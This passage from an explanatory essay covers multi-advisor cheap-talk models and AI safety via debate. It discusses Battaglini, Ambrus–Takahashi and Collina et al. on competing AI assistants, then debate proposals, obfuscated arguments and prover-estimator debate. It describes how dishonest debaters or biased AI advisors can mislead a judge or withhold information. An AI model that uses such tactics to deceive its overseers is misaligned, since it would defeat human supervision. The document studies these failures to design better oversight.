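A second advisor biased in the same direction adds nothing because it does not object to the exaggerations that matter. Suppose that when the state is just below the boundary between two cells, both advisors prefer the action for the upper cell. The first advisor then gains by claiming that the state is in the upper cell, because the second will not bring the action down to the one for the lower cell. The boundary can hold only if at least one advisor does not prefer the upper cell's action there. As in the game with a single advisor, this requires the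 upper cell to be longer than the lower one by at least 4b, where b is the smaller of the two biases. The less biased advisor could convey as much information alone.

Consulting both advisors can lead to worse decisions than consulting one. In an example from a 1999 draft of *A Model of Expertise*, the first advisor has a bias of 1/40 and the second a bias of 1/9, or $2,500 and about $11,100 in the investment example. In one equilibrium where both advisors influence the decision, the cuts are at about $600, $12,200 and $33,900, so the top range covers two thirds of the scale, and the typical error is $15,800. The first advisor, consulted alone, could divide the scale at $10,000, $30,000 and $60,000, for a typical error of $9,100. According to the draft, before the state is known, all three parties, including the second advisor, would agree to consult only the first.

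An advisor with the opposite bias is useful because it gains from objecting. Suppose the first advisor to speak is biased upward by $5,000 and the second is biased downward by $5,000. When the first advisor claims $10,000 or more, the user lets the second either accept that figure or replace it with any figure at least $10,000 lower.

If the right sum is $40,000, the downward advisor wants $35,000. When the upward advisor truthfully reports $40,000, the downward advisor can accept that figure or object and get $30,000. Both are $5,000 from what it wants, so it has no reason to object. If the upward advisor claims $42,000 instead, the downward advisor can accept that or object and get at most $32,000. It objects because $32,000 is closer to $35,000, and the upward advisor ends up with $32,000 instead of the $40,000 it would have got by being honest. Larger exaggerations also leave the upward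 advisor with less than $40,000.

The $10,000 gap must be exactly twice the downward advisor's bias. The downward advisor would object to honest claims if the gap were smaller and let small exaggerations pass if it were larger.

This is why the user doesn't always learn the right sum. If the upward advisor claims $8,000, an objection would have to bring the investment down to minus $2,000, which is impossible. Small exaggerations therefore go unpunished when the right sum is below $10,000. The user then learns only that the sum is below $10,000, and invests $5,000. If the right sum is above $10,000, the user learns it exactly.

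The table gives the typical error on $100,000 when two advisors have equal and opposite biases and use this scheme.

| Size of each bias | One advisor alone | Both, one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $12,600 | $900 |
| $10,000 | $17,600 | $2,600 |
| $25,000 | $28,900 | $10,200 |
| $40,000 | $28,900 | $20,700 |
| $50,000 | $28,900 | $28,900 |

At a bias of $40,000, neither advisor would convey anything alone, but together they reveal every sum above $80,000. At $50,000, an objection would have to lower the investment by $100,000, so the second advisor has no usable objection to any claim. The first advisor is then effectively alone and, with a bias that large, conveys nothing. The 1999 draft says that a cabinet of extremists has no value and that consulting two advisors does not help if an extremist speaks last.

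The order therefore matters a lot when only one advisor is extreme. Suppose one wants $60,000 too much and the other $5,000 too little. If the extreme advisor speaks first, the moderate one can check its claims, and the typical error is about $900. If the extreme advisor speaks last, the user can do no better than consulting the moderate one alone, and the typical error is $12,600.

### Giving the first advisor a rebuttal

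Krishna and Morgan show that opposed advisors can reveal everything they know in a longer debate that includes a rebuttal. Unlike in some proposals for debate between AI systems, nobody checks the advisors' statements. The result depends only on what each advisor would gain by continuing to disagree.

With two biases of $5,000, the extra round is needed only for claims below $10,000, where a simple objection fails. The following rules are enough:

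1. The upward advisor names a figure.
2. The downward advisor accepts it or names another. If it names a higher figure, the user invests that, because an advisor who wants less has no reason to raise the figure falsely.
3. If the downward advisor names a lower figure, the upward advisor either concedes or insists. If it concedes, the user invests the lower figure. If it insists, the user invests either its original figure or the challenger's figure plus $10,000, whichever is higher.

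Suppose the right sum to invest is $4,000 and the upward advisor claims it is $8,000. The downward advisor replies that it is $4,000. The user will invest $4,000 if the upward advisor concedes and $14,000 if it insists. The upward advisor wants the user to invest $9,000, and both amounts are $5,000 away from that. It gains nothing by insisting, so it concedes, and the user invests the right sum despite the exaggeration.

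Now suppose the right sum is $8,000 and the downward advisor challenges the upward advisor's claim with the same figure of $4,000. The upward advisor wants $13,000, so it insists and gets $14,000. The downward advisor wanted $3,000 and could have had $8,000 by accepting the claim, so the false challenge left it with a worse result.

If the upward advisor insists in its rebuttal, the result overshoots. It will accept that only if the right sum is higher than the challenger's figure, so its decision to insist or concede shows the user whether the challenge was justified. The user had no such test in the single round, where the downward advisor had the last word.

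These rules work whenever the two biases add up to at most 1/2, the same limit as for simultaneous reports. A longer debate cannot raise that limit unless the advisors randomize. In a debate of any length, an advisor can behave as it would if the right sum were different, so the outcome must avoid the same two ranges as before.

Allowing rebuttal does not bring full revelation when both advisors want a figure above the right one. Suppose the right sum is $40,000, the first advisor wants $45,000, and the second wants even more. If the first claims $41,000, the second will not challenge the claim to bring the figure down, because it prefers $41,000 to $40,000. It might challenge to push the figure up, but that could hurt the first advisor only if the figure rose above $50,000, since the first prefers anything between $40,000 and $50,000 to the truth. But the first advisor speaks last. If the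 second could still force such a high figure on it after a false claim of $41,000, it could do much the same after an honest one, and honest reporting would break down. The first advisor therefore still gains from small exaggerations. When advisors are biased in the same direction, the better remedy is to ask them separately. This is easy with AI systems, because the user can put the same question to each in its own conversation.

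### What the user has to know

The lower-report rule requires the least knowledge of the biases, because the user needs to know only that both advisors lean upwards, not by how much. If the user is mistaken and one of them leans $5,000 downwards, that advisor reports $35,000 when the right sum is $40,000, and the user chooses $35,000. The user then does as well as it would by delegating the decision to that advisor.

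When the advisors have opposed biases and report simultaneously, the user has to know which way each one leans, but needs only an upper limit on the size of each bias. A response that deters an advisor with a bias of $20,000 also deters one with a bias of $5,000, so the scheme works as long as the two limits sum to at most $50,000. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) finds more generally that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one that is robust to the principal's uncertainty about the advisors' biases.

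When the advisors speak in turn, the user needs to know their biases more exactly. Suppose the downward advisor's bias is $5,000 but the user believes it is $6,000 and requires objections to be at least $12,000 below the claim. The upward advisor can then exaggerate by up to $1,000 without provoking an objection. If the user instead believes the bias is $4,000, the required gap is only $8,000, and the downward advisor objects even to honest claims, lowering the investment by $8,000. Overestimating the last speaker's bias is therefore safer than underestimating it. In a debate with a rebuttal, the user needs to know both biases, because the upward advisor's bias determines how far the investment should overshoot when that advisor insists.

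All these schemes also require both advisors to see the state perfectly and the user to know that they do. Suppose two opposed advisors are honest but read the accounts slightly differently, so that the upward advisor reports $40,100 and the downward advisor reports $40,000. With biases of $5,000, the user has to invest at most $30,100 or at least $50,000, so a $100 discrepancy between honest reports causes an error of about $10,000. The discrepancy causes a smaller error under the lower-report rule, but mistakes weaken that rule too, because an advisor who exaggerates will sometimes raise the lower figure if the other advisor may have read the accounts too optimistically.

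Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, considers only equilibria that withstand a broad class of beliefs about noise in what the advisors observe. For given biases, full revelation is then impossible, even when the scale of possible answers is very wide. Reports convey only intervals, as they do with one advisor, and the user does best to consult advisors whose biases are small and opposed. Battaglini's main result avoids this limit when a decision has more than one dimension, because two advisors may then disagree with the user about different things.

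## Advisors whose biases point in different directions

Suppose the user has to decide how much to invest in each of two businesses, a bakery and a bicycle shop. The state is now a pair of numbers, such as $40,000 for the bakery and $25,000 for the shop, and the user's loss is the sum of the two squared errors. An advisor's bias is also a pair of numbers, so it has a direction as well as a size. In two quite different models, advisors whose biases point in different directions help the user more than advisors with small biases do.

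### Asking each advisor about the other's business

One advisor wants the user to invest b more than the right sum in the bakery but agrees with the user about the shop, so its bias is (b, 0). The other wants the user to invest c more than the right sum in the shop but agrees about the bakery, so its bias is (0, c). For now, the right sums can take any value, even a negative one. The user questions the advisors separately, taking the figure for the shop from the first and the figure for the bakery from the second.

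If the shop's advisor tells the truth, the user invests the right sum in the bakery whatever the bakery's advisor says. The bakery's advisor can influence only the sum invested in the shop, a₂, and its loss is

b² + (a₂ − θ₂)²

The first term is fixed, so the advisor does best to report θ₂ truthfully. The shop's advisor also does best to report truthfully, so the user learns both sums exactly. This holds whether b is $5,000 or $500,000. In effect, the user delegates one decision to each advisor, but chooses a decision on which that advisor and the user agree.

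Battaglini proved that two advisors can reveal everything in this way, however large the conflict, unless their biases are parallel. The general rule needs one piece of notation. For two pairs of numbers x and y, write x·y for x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, which measures how far y extends in the direction of x. If the advisors' biases are the pairs p and q, the first advisor reports q·θ and the second reports p·θ. Each advisor therefore reports how far the state extends in the direction of the other's bias. The first advisor's loss is

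|a − θ − p|² = |a − θ|² − 2p·(a − θ) + |p|²

When the second advisor reports truthfully, p·a equals p·θ, so the middle term is zero. The last term is constant, so the first advisor minimizes the same loss as the user, |a − θ|². Each report narrows the state to a line, and because the two lines are not parallel, they cross at exactly one point, which is the state.

For example, suppose the first advisor wants the user to invest $30,000 too much in the bakery, and the second wants $20,000 too much in each business. Their biases point in different directions, although both want more in the bakery. The user asks the second advisor how much to invest in the bakery and the first how much to invest in total. If the right sums are $40,000 for the bakery and $25,000 for the shop, the second advisor reports $40,000 and the first reports $65,000. Changing the total would alter only the investment in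 the shop, where the first advisor wants what the user wants. Changing the bakery's sum would only move money between the businesses, which would make the second advisor worse off because it wants the same excess in both.

The two reports concern different things and cannot contradict each other, so the user never has to threaten a bad decision to keep the advisors honest. Small observation errors also do little harm unless the biases are nearly parallel. If the biases were one degree apart, a $100 error in one report would move the crossing point by about $5,700.

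The user has to know the direction of each bias but not its size. A mistake about the direction leads to bad decisions. If the bakery's advisor also wants $2,000 too much in the shop and the user doesn't know it, the advisor will overstate the shop's figure by $2,000 and the user will overinvest in the shop by the same amount. According to Battaglini, neither advisor has to know the other's ideal decision as long as the user knows both.

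The order of speaking can matter too. In the example with the total, suppose the second advisor hears the first one's report. The first can overstate the total by $30,000, knowing that the second will respond by overstating the bakery's sum by $15,000. The user then invests $15,000 too much in each business, which both advisors prefer to the result of truthful reports. This cannot happen when the biases are perpendicular, as in the first example, because the second advisor does best by reporting the truth whatever the first said.

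Battaglini applied the result to legislatures. Political scientists had expected, from one-quantity models, that specialist committees with more extreme preferences would be less informative, yet many committees in the US Congress are more extreme than the chamber they advise. Such committees can still be informative when there are several issues to decide. His motivating example, the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, fits the theory only loosely. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while opponents talked about jobs. In the equilibrium, legislators would believe each side on the subject where that side's aims matched their own, but this was probably not the subject that side chose to talk about.

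### When the right answers have limits

Now suppose the user has $100,000 to divide among the bakery, the shop and a savings account. If the right sums are $60,000 for the bakery and $30,000 for the shop, the shop's advisor truthfully reports $60,000 for the bakery. The bakery's advisor could then report $50,000 for the shop. Either figure could be right on its own, but they cannot both be right, because they add up to $110,000, more than the user has.

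Ambrus and Takahashi raised this objection using the example of a government budget divided between education, the military and healthcare. The user has to decide what to do when the two reports can't both be true, and a bad choice can reward lying. If the user responded by putting all the money in the bakery, an advisor that wanted to put $40,000 too much there would deliberately contradict the other advisor.

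The user can solve this case by asking both advisors for both sums and investing the lower figure for each business, as with two upward-biased advisors on a single question. The lower figures always fit the budget.

The remedy fails if one advisor wants to take money away from a business that the other favors. Suppose the first advisor wants to move $60,000 from the shop to the bakery, and the second wants the shop to get just $1,000 more than it should. The first reports that the right sums are $0 for the bakery and $99,000 for the shop, and the second reports $0 for the bakery and $100,000 for the shop.

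- If the second report is true, the first advisor lied. With a bias this large, it prefers every other possible division of the money to the true one, so the user can deter the lie only by investing $100,000 in the shop.
- If the first report is true, the second advisor lied, and investing $100,000 in the shop gives it exactly what it wants.

No response deters both lies, so full revelation is impossible. Making the second advisor's bias smaller would not help, because the same problem would arise with reports closer together.

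Ambrus and Takahashi found that when the range of states is bounded, two advisors can reveal everything, however large their biases, if and only if a single possible state lies as far as possible against both biases. If the advisors contradict each other, the user can then act as if that state were the true one. In the budget example with two upward-biased advisors, it is the state in which neither business deserves any money. If the possible states form a disc, such a state exists only if the biases have exactly the same direction. For any other pair of directions, full revelation is possible only if neither bias is longer than the disc's radius.

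The size of the biases therefore matters again when the range of answers is limited. But moderate biases don't prevent full revelation in these models. It is always possible if the lengths of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two possible states.

In these equilibria, the decision may still change drastically when the reports differ only slightly. Ambrus and Takahashi also asked what is possible if a small difference between the reports is allowed to change the decision only slightly. For two quantities and a range with a smooth edge, full revelation is then impossible, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. The states that prevent full revelation lie close to the edge.

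Even under this stricter requirement, some equilibrium is better for the user than babbling if the biases are not exactly opposed, the average state lies inside the range, and a mild condition holds on how likely the states near the average are. The same equilibrium still works when the biases become larger, so the amount of information does not shrink to zero.

### When news about one quantity affects another

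If the right sums for the bakery and the shop are unrelated, the user can learn the shop's figure from the bakery's advisor alone. The user can't infer anything about the bakery from the shop's figure, so the advisor has no reason to distort it.

The right sums are usually related, for example because both businesses depend on the same local economy. Suppose that each extra $1,000 in the shop's right sum raises the user's estimate for the bakery by $500. An advisor that wants the user to invest $30,000 too much in the bakery then has a reason to exaggerate the shop's prospects. If the user believed its reports, and the bakery's right sum matched the estimate the user would make from the shop's true figure, the advisor would do best to overstate the shop's figure by $12,000. This would bring the investment in the bakery $6,000 closer to the sum the advisor wants.

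*On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) showed that this spillover limits what a single advisor can convey. The larger the conflict, the more the advisor cares about how each message also affects the disputed quantity. An earlier version, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, concluded that a single advisor with a large enough bias conveys nothing except in knife-edge cases.

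One such case is an advisor that exaggerates both sums equally. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives conditions under which an expert can credibly rank several issues. If the advisor says that the bakery deserves more than the shop, the user invests more in the bakery and less in the shop, so the advisor cannot exaggerate both. When the two right sums are independent and uniform between $0 and $100,000, ranking them removes a third of the user's squared error. The advisor can also reveal the exact difference between them, which removes half the error, however large the bias. The ranking remains credible under small asymmetries, but Levy and Razin's result implies that such equilibria generally break down as the conflict grows without limit.

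A moderately biased advisor can still benefit from advising on two quantities instead of one. Levy and Razin give an example with a bias of $40,000 on one quantity and $30,000 on the other. Either bias would rule out any communication if its quantity were the only one at stake. With both at stake, the advisor can credibly recommend either $75,400 and $25,400 or $40,000 and $59,600. This removes about 29 percent of the squared error, and the equilibrium still exists if the biases change slightly.

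A second advisor solves the spillover problem completely if both advisors know the same facts. The user then learns the right sum for the bakery from the shop's advisor, and news about the shop cannot change the user's estimate of that sum. If the shop's advisor knows the sum only roughly, news about the shop still affects the estimate, and the bakery's advisor again has a reason to exaggerate.

### When the user's interests lie between those of the AI systems

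The second model applies to decisions of any kind, including a choice between two products. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can consult several AI systems, none of them well aligned. They assume that the user's payoff is close to a weighted average of the systems' payoffs. Formally, there are weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and summing to 1, and a constant d, such that

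|w₁U₁(a, θ) + … + w_kU_k(a, θ) + d − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Here u is the user's payoff, Uᵢ is the payoff of system i, and all payoffs are between 0 and 1. This is a convex-hull condition, because the convex hull of a set of payoff functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The number ε measures how far the best average is from the user's payoff in the worst case.

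One example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's payoff depends on how well the patient does but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If every company has a system in the market, these biases cancel out when the systems' payoffs are averaged, and the average matches the doctor's payoff.

The model differs from cheap talk in its timing. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which specifies how its system will respond at every point in a conversation. The user sees all these rules and decides how to question the systems. The state is drawn only after this, and then the conversations begin. An equilibrium is a set of rules in which no provider would gain by changing only its own.

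A household choosing between a heat pump and a boiler shows how competition helps. The heat pump is right for 60 percent of households, but only the sellers' AI assistants can tell which ones. A household gets 1 if it buys the right product and 0 otherwise. Each assistant gets the household's payoff, plus 3 if the household buys its own seller's product. Since every household buys one or the other, the average of the assistants' payoffs is the household's payoff plus 1.5, so ε is zero.

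Neither assistant would be useful alone. The heat pump assistant would give no information, because uninformed households already buy heat pumps. The boiler assistant would commit to recommending a boiler to every household that needs one and to two thirds of those that do not. A household told to buy a boiler then has an even chance of needing one, so it is just willing to follow the recommendation. In both cases, 60 percent of households get the right product, the same as with no advice.

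If both assistants are on the market and follow these rules, 80 percent of households buy boilers. The heat pump assistant's average payoff is 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. It would get 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 by telling every household the truth, so it switches. Under any pair of rules that leaves a share m of households with the wrong product, the two assistants' gains from switching to the truth add up to 2m, because any sale that one gains the other loses. At least one of them therefore gains by switching, so in every equilibrium all households buy the right product.

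This works only if the assistants take each other into account. In the example, a household that combined the advice of two assistants, each designed as if it were the only one, would still be right only 60 percent of the time. Collina and colleagues make the same point with a prosecutor and a defense attorney who advise a judge.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the household example. It assumes that a perfectly aligned system could teach the user which action is best. If the convex-hull condition also holds, the user's expected payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would provide. The proof uses the weights in that condition to take a weighted sum of the providers' gains from switching to the aligned system's rule. Because that rule would teach the user the best action, the user behaves the same way whichever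 provider switches.

The second theorem applies when an aligned system could only help the user estimate how good each action is. The user must commit to reporting their current estimates honestly in every round and then choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × estimated payoff). This makes the user more likely to choose actions with higher estimated payoffs, but small differences between the systems' explanations don't cause large changes in the user's choice. The theorem also assumes that the user's information overlaps with the systems' information, so that knowing one makes the other less valuable. Under these conditions, the user gets close to the best possible payoff in every equilibrium if the conversation is long enough.

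For two actions, the formula for "long enough" requires about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee with 99 percent probability that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the systems, selects the one with the highest expected payoff, and talks only to that one. In every equilibrium the user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would provide, this time without any assumption about what such a system could teach. If the selected system were worse than that, at least one rival would gain by offering the aligned system's rule and winning the user. Of the three theorems, this one is closest to what a company does when it tests several AI products and signs a contract with one provider.

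### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

The condition might hold because providers have competing commercial interests, or because developers all aim for the user's payoff and miss in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems would be enough in the second case if the misses were independent and averaged out to zero. With ten actions, ten states and an ε of 0.05, about 1,660 equally weighted systems are enough to meet the condition with 95 percent probability. Few markets have that many independently developed models, so the condition is more plausible if well-chosen weights can meet it with fewer systems.

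They tested this on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, simulated the user by scoring each scenario as an everyday person relying on intuition would. It then scored the scenarios again under 100 reworded versions of the prompt, which represented 100 imperfectly aligned systems. The researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced the user's scores, and measured the error on scenarios they had not used to fit the weights. In a second test, average human ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset replaced the simulated user's scores.

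| Reduction in squared error compared with the best single system | Moral scenarios | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights that sum to 1 | 52 percent | 71 percent |
| Best non-negative weights with any sum | 52 percent | 75 percent |

Weighting the systems equally worked poorly, and on the film ratings it did worse than the best single system. The best non-negative weighting used only about 18 of the 100 systems for the moral scenarios and 26 for the films. Results were similar when the prompts described distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

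A third test compared people's answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys with nine language models' answers to the same questions. For randomly chosen respondents, the best non-negative combination of models consistently matched the person's answers more closely than any single model did.

These results support the idea that a combination of models can match the user better than any single model. They do not show that ε is small, because the theorems need a bound on the largest error over all actions and states, and the experiments measured average squared error. A 52 percent cut in squared error also reduces the typical error by only about 31 percent. The test with moral scenarios favored the idea, because rewording a single prompt is likely to scatter the systems' scores around the user's.

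Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of the game in which the user selects one system. They used two invented payoff tables and one based on film ratings by fans of different genres, each with only five or six systems. The user's payoff was never below the theoretical bound and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second system significantly raised the user's payoff. The providers in these calculations were ideal optimizers, so the results illustrate the theorem but are not evidence about how real companies or language models would compete.

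### How the two kinds of diversity differ

With squared losses, the convex-hull condition holds exactly when some weighted average of the biases is zero. Suppose one advisor wants $30,000 too much and another wants $20,000 too little. Weighting their payoffs by 2/5 and 3/5 cancels the biases and gives the user's payoff minus a constant. Battaglini's condition requires two biases that are not parallel. Three advisors can satisfy both conditions, but two biased advisors never can, because their biases cancel only if they are exactly opposed, and opposed biases are parallel. The table gives biases in thousands of dollars, first for the bakery and then for the shop.

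| Biases | Battaglini's condition | Convex-hull condition |
|---|---|---|
| (30, 0) and (0, 20) | yes | no |
| (30, 0) and (−20, 0) | no | yes |
| (30, 0) and (20, 0) | no | no |
| (30, 0), (0, 20) and (−20, −20) | yes | yes |

Neither condition requires the individual biases to be small. But the table shows only when each condition holds. In this game, once providers can commit, even a single biased advisor would choose to tell the whole truth, so the convex-hull condition adds nothing. Competition matters in cases like the household's, where each seller wants the same purchase whatever the facts are.

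Commitment is essential there. If the two assistants could not commit, and instead sent messages after seeing which product was right, the heat pump assistant would always try to maximize the chance of a heat pump sale and the boiler assistant would always try to minimize it. Their contest would be the same whichever product was right, so the chance of a heat pump sale would not depend on whether the household needed one. The advice would be worthless, even though the convex-hull condition would still hold exactly. In Battaglini's model, neither the advisors nor the user needs to commit, and the user makes the best decision given the reports.

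Collina and colleagues justify assuming commitment by pointing out that providers deploy models with fixed weights. Fixed weights alone do not amount to commitment, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithm showed, but the assumption is more reasonable if providers can see how purchases change when they publish a new version. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap-talk models may become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory and adapt over time.

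The user also needs different knowledge in the two models. In Battaglini's model, the user has to know the direction of each advisor's bias to ask the right questions. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user has to know how each system behaves and draw correct conclusions from what it says, but doesn't have to know the systems' aims or the weights in the condition. The third theorem requires less knowledge, because the user only has to work out how well they would do with each system, which they could learn from a long enough trial.

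When all the advisors are biased in the same direction, the convex-hull guarantee can fail. If both assistants in the household example work for heat pump sellers and gain 3 from any heat pump sale, there is an equilibrium in which neither gives any information and 40 percent of households buy the wrong product. Each assistant gets 3.6 on average and would get only 2.8 by telling the truth. Adding more assistants with the same bias would not remove this equilibrium. Truth-telling by both is also an equilibrium, since neither can hide what the other reveals, but both assistants prefer the uninformative one. Battaglini's scheme is less vulnerable to a shared bias, because two advisors who both want more invested in the bakery can still reveal everything as long as only one of them also wants more in the shop.

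## Debate in which statements can be checked

So far the user has had to act on reports that nobody could check. Now suppose the user has time to look up one entry in the business's accounts, but not to audit them all. An advisor who claims that the right sum is $45,000 must then say what the figure is based on, and a rival who has read the same accounts can point to an entry that contradicts it.

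Researchers who want to supervise advanced AI systems through debate rely on this kind of checking. They propose training two systems to argue before a judge and rewarding whichever one the judge believes. In Crawford and Sobel's game, advice is informative because the advisor and the user both dislike large errors. Debaters care only about beating each other, so they have no shared interest in a good decision, but the judge can check some of what they say.

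### Rival advisors with evidence

Economists had already studied disclosure, in which advisors can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. As with the good and bad projects, a single advisor gains nothing by hiding evidence if the user assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

This requires a shrewd user who knows what the advisor wants and what evidence it could have shown. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition between advisors can make up for a lack of shrewdness. Suppose the user takes the evidence at face value, the right sum to invest is $40,000, and two advisors can each prove it. One wants the user to invest $5,000 too much and the other $5,000 too little. If the evidence shown so far would lead the user to invest $43,000, the advisor who wants less gains by proving the true figure, and if it would lead to $37,000,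 the advisor who wants more does. Any mistake is therefore corrected, even though the user knows nothing about either bias. But if both advisors want the user to invest at least $5,000 too much, neither will correct an investment of $43,000. Competition protects a trusting user only if, for every possible mistake, some advisor would prefer that the user knew the truth and can prove it.

Few advisors can prove an exact figure, since it might depend on hundreds of entries, too many to show. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that advisors with conflicting aims may need to prove very little. It can be enough for a rival to have some evidence against each false claim. An advisor who falsely claims a total of $45,000 and lists the entries behind it must misstate at least one of them, and the rival has to show only that one. The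 user can then believe any claim that the rival fails to refute.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems that relies on refutation. Two systems answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by debating each other many times. Once trained, they can answer questions without a debate.

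The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a system that learns to win also learns to be honest, because a lie gives its opponent an easy victory. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test a single number, but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice has to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she must misstate at least one, perhaps by claiming 11 between 51 and 100. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and she has to split it again. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, such as 91, and the judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13.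 For the primes up to a billion, 30 splits are enough.

The debate is short because it follows only one line of argument. This works only if the judge treats a single refuted statement as decisive, even when that debater's other points sound convincing. But in ordinary debating contests, speakers lose credit for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered.

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program that has only limited time. (Formally, its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) The argument then goes as follows:

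1. Alone, the program can answer only the questions it can work out quickly. These form the class P.
2. If one AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. These form the class NP.
3. If Bob can reply, Alice wins under perfect play exactly when she has a statement that no reply can defeat. Each further turn adds another condition of this kind, which allows for more complicated questions.
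4. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final, simple question. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not as a prediction about people and trained systems.

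"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly from six random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image named different digits, then took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images, although its opponent could choose the false digit that was easiest to defend. When the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won on 74.4 percent. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested selective disclosure by rivals and not whether a judge can recognise an outright lie.

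### When the truth loses

Debate can fail even if every piece of evidence is genuine. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debaters who know every feature of the world and take turns revealing N features each. The judge can verify one feature, which is enough to deter lies about any of them. After each revelation, the judge updates by Bayes' rule. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

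The debate reaches the correct answer if that answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a business is sound only if all ten of its accounts are in order, and each account is equally likely to be in order or not. In fact all ten are in order, but each debater can show only five. The honest debater shows five good accounts, and its opponent talks about irrelevant matters. The judge calculates that the other five accounts have a 1 in 32 chance of all being in order, and so rejects the true claim that the business is sound.

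This judge fails because it ignores how the debaters choose their evidence. A sceptical judge would notice that the opponent could have won by showing a single bad account but didn't. Scepticism doesn't help in another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, where the question is whether the number of bad accounts is odd or even. The judge learns nothing until the last account is known, so it can't infer anything from an opponent's silence either. In a third example, a debater raises a problem that looks fatal and takes several turns to explain away, and the debate ends before the honest debater can finish.

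Kovařík and Carey expect debate to work better if debaters can make broad claims and the judge holds them to those claims. This solves the odd-or-even problem. Alice states the condition of all ten accounts, Bob names one he says she misreported, and the judge looks it up.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read when debaters cross-examine each other this way. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it, which is about 23 bits for a calculation with a million yes-or-no steps. They also proved that, for any question an efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. As in the original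 argument, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real systems have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but to identify it Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he picks a range at random, he will probably choose a true claim, and his chances get worse as Alice splits the ranges further.

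One response is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024. It requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, so that an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But this loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive. For a large piece of software, for example, the debaters would have to explain how every part works and why.

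*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead does not require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the example, he gives each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the number is not prime. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong the estimate is. She cannot find the factor either, so she can do little better than pick a range at random and say that it contains no factor. Bob's estimate for that range is then wrong by only ten percentage points. If she splits the range into ten smaller ones, his error shrinks to about one point.

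The method requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier version's definition of stability. An honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows whether each smaller claim is true. If its only argument is unstable, it may lose even when it is right. A dishonest prover cannot gain on average, whether or not its argument is stable, provided that Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice. The bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each additional claim Alice may make per round, so that number has to stay small.

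This guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so the method can fail on a particular one. Another limit is that Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, so training has to find a new response whenever her strategy changes.

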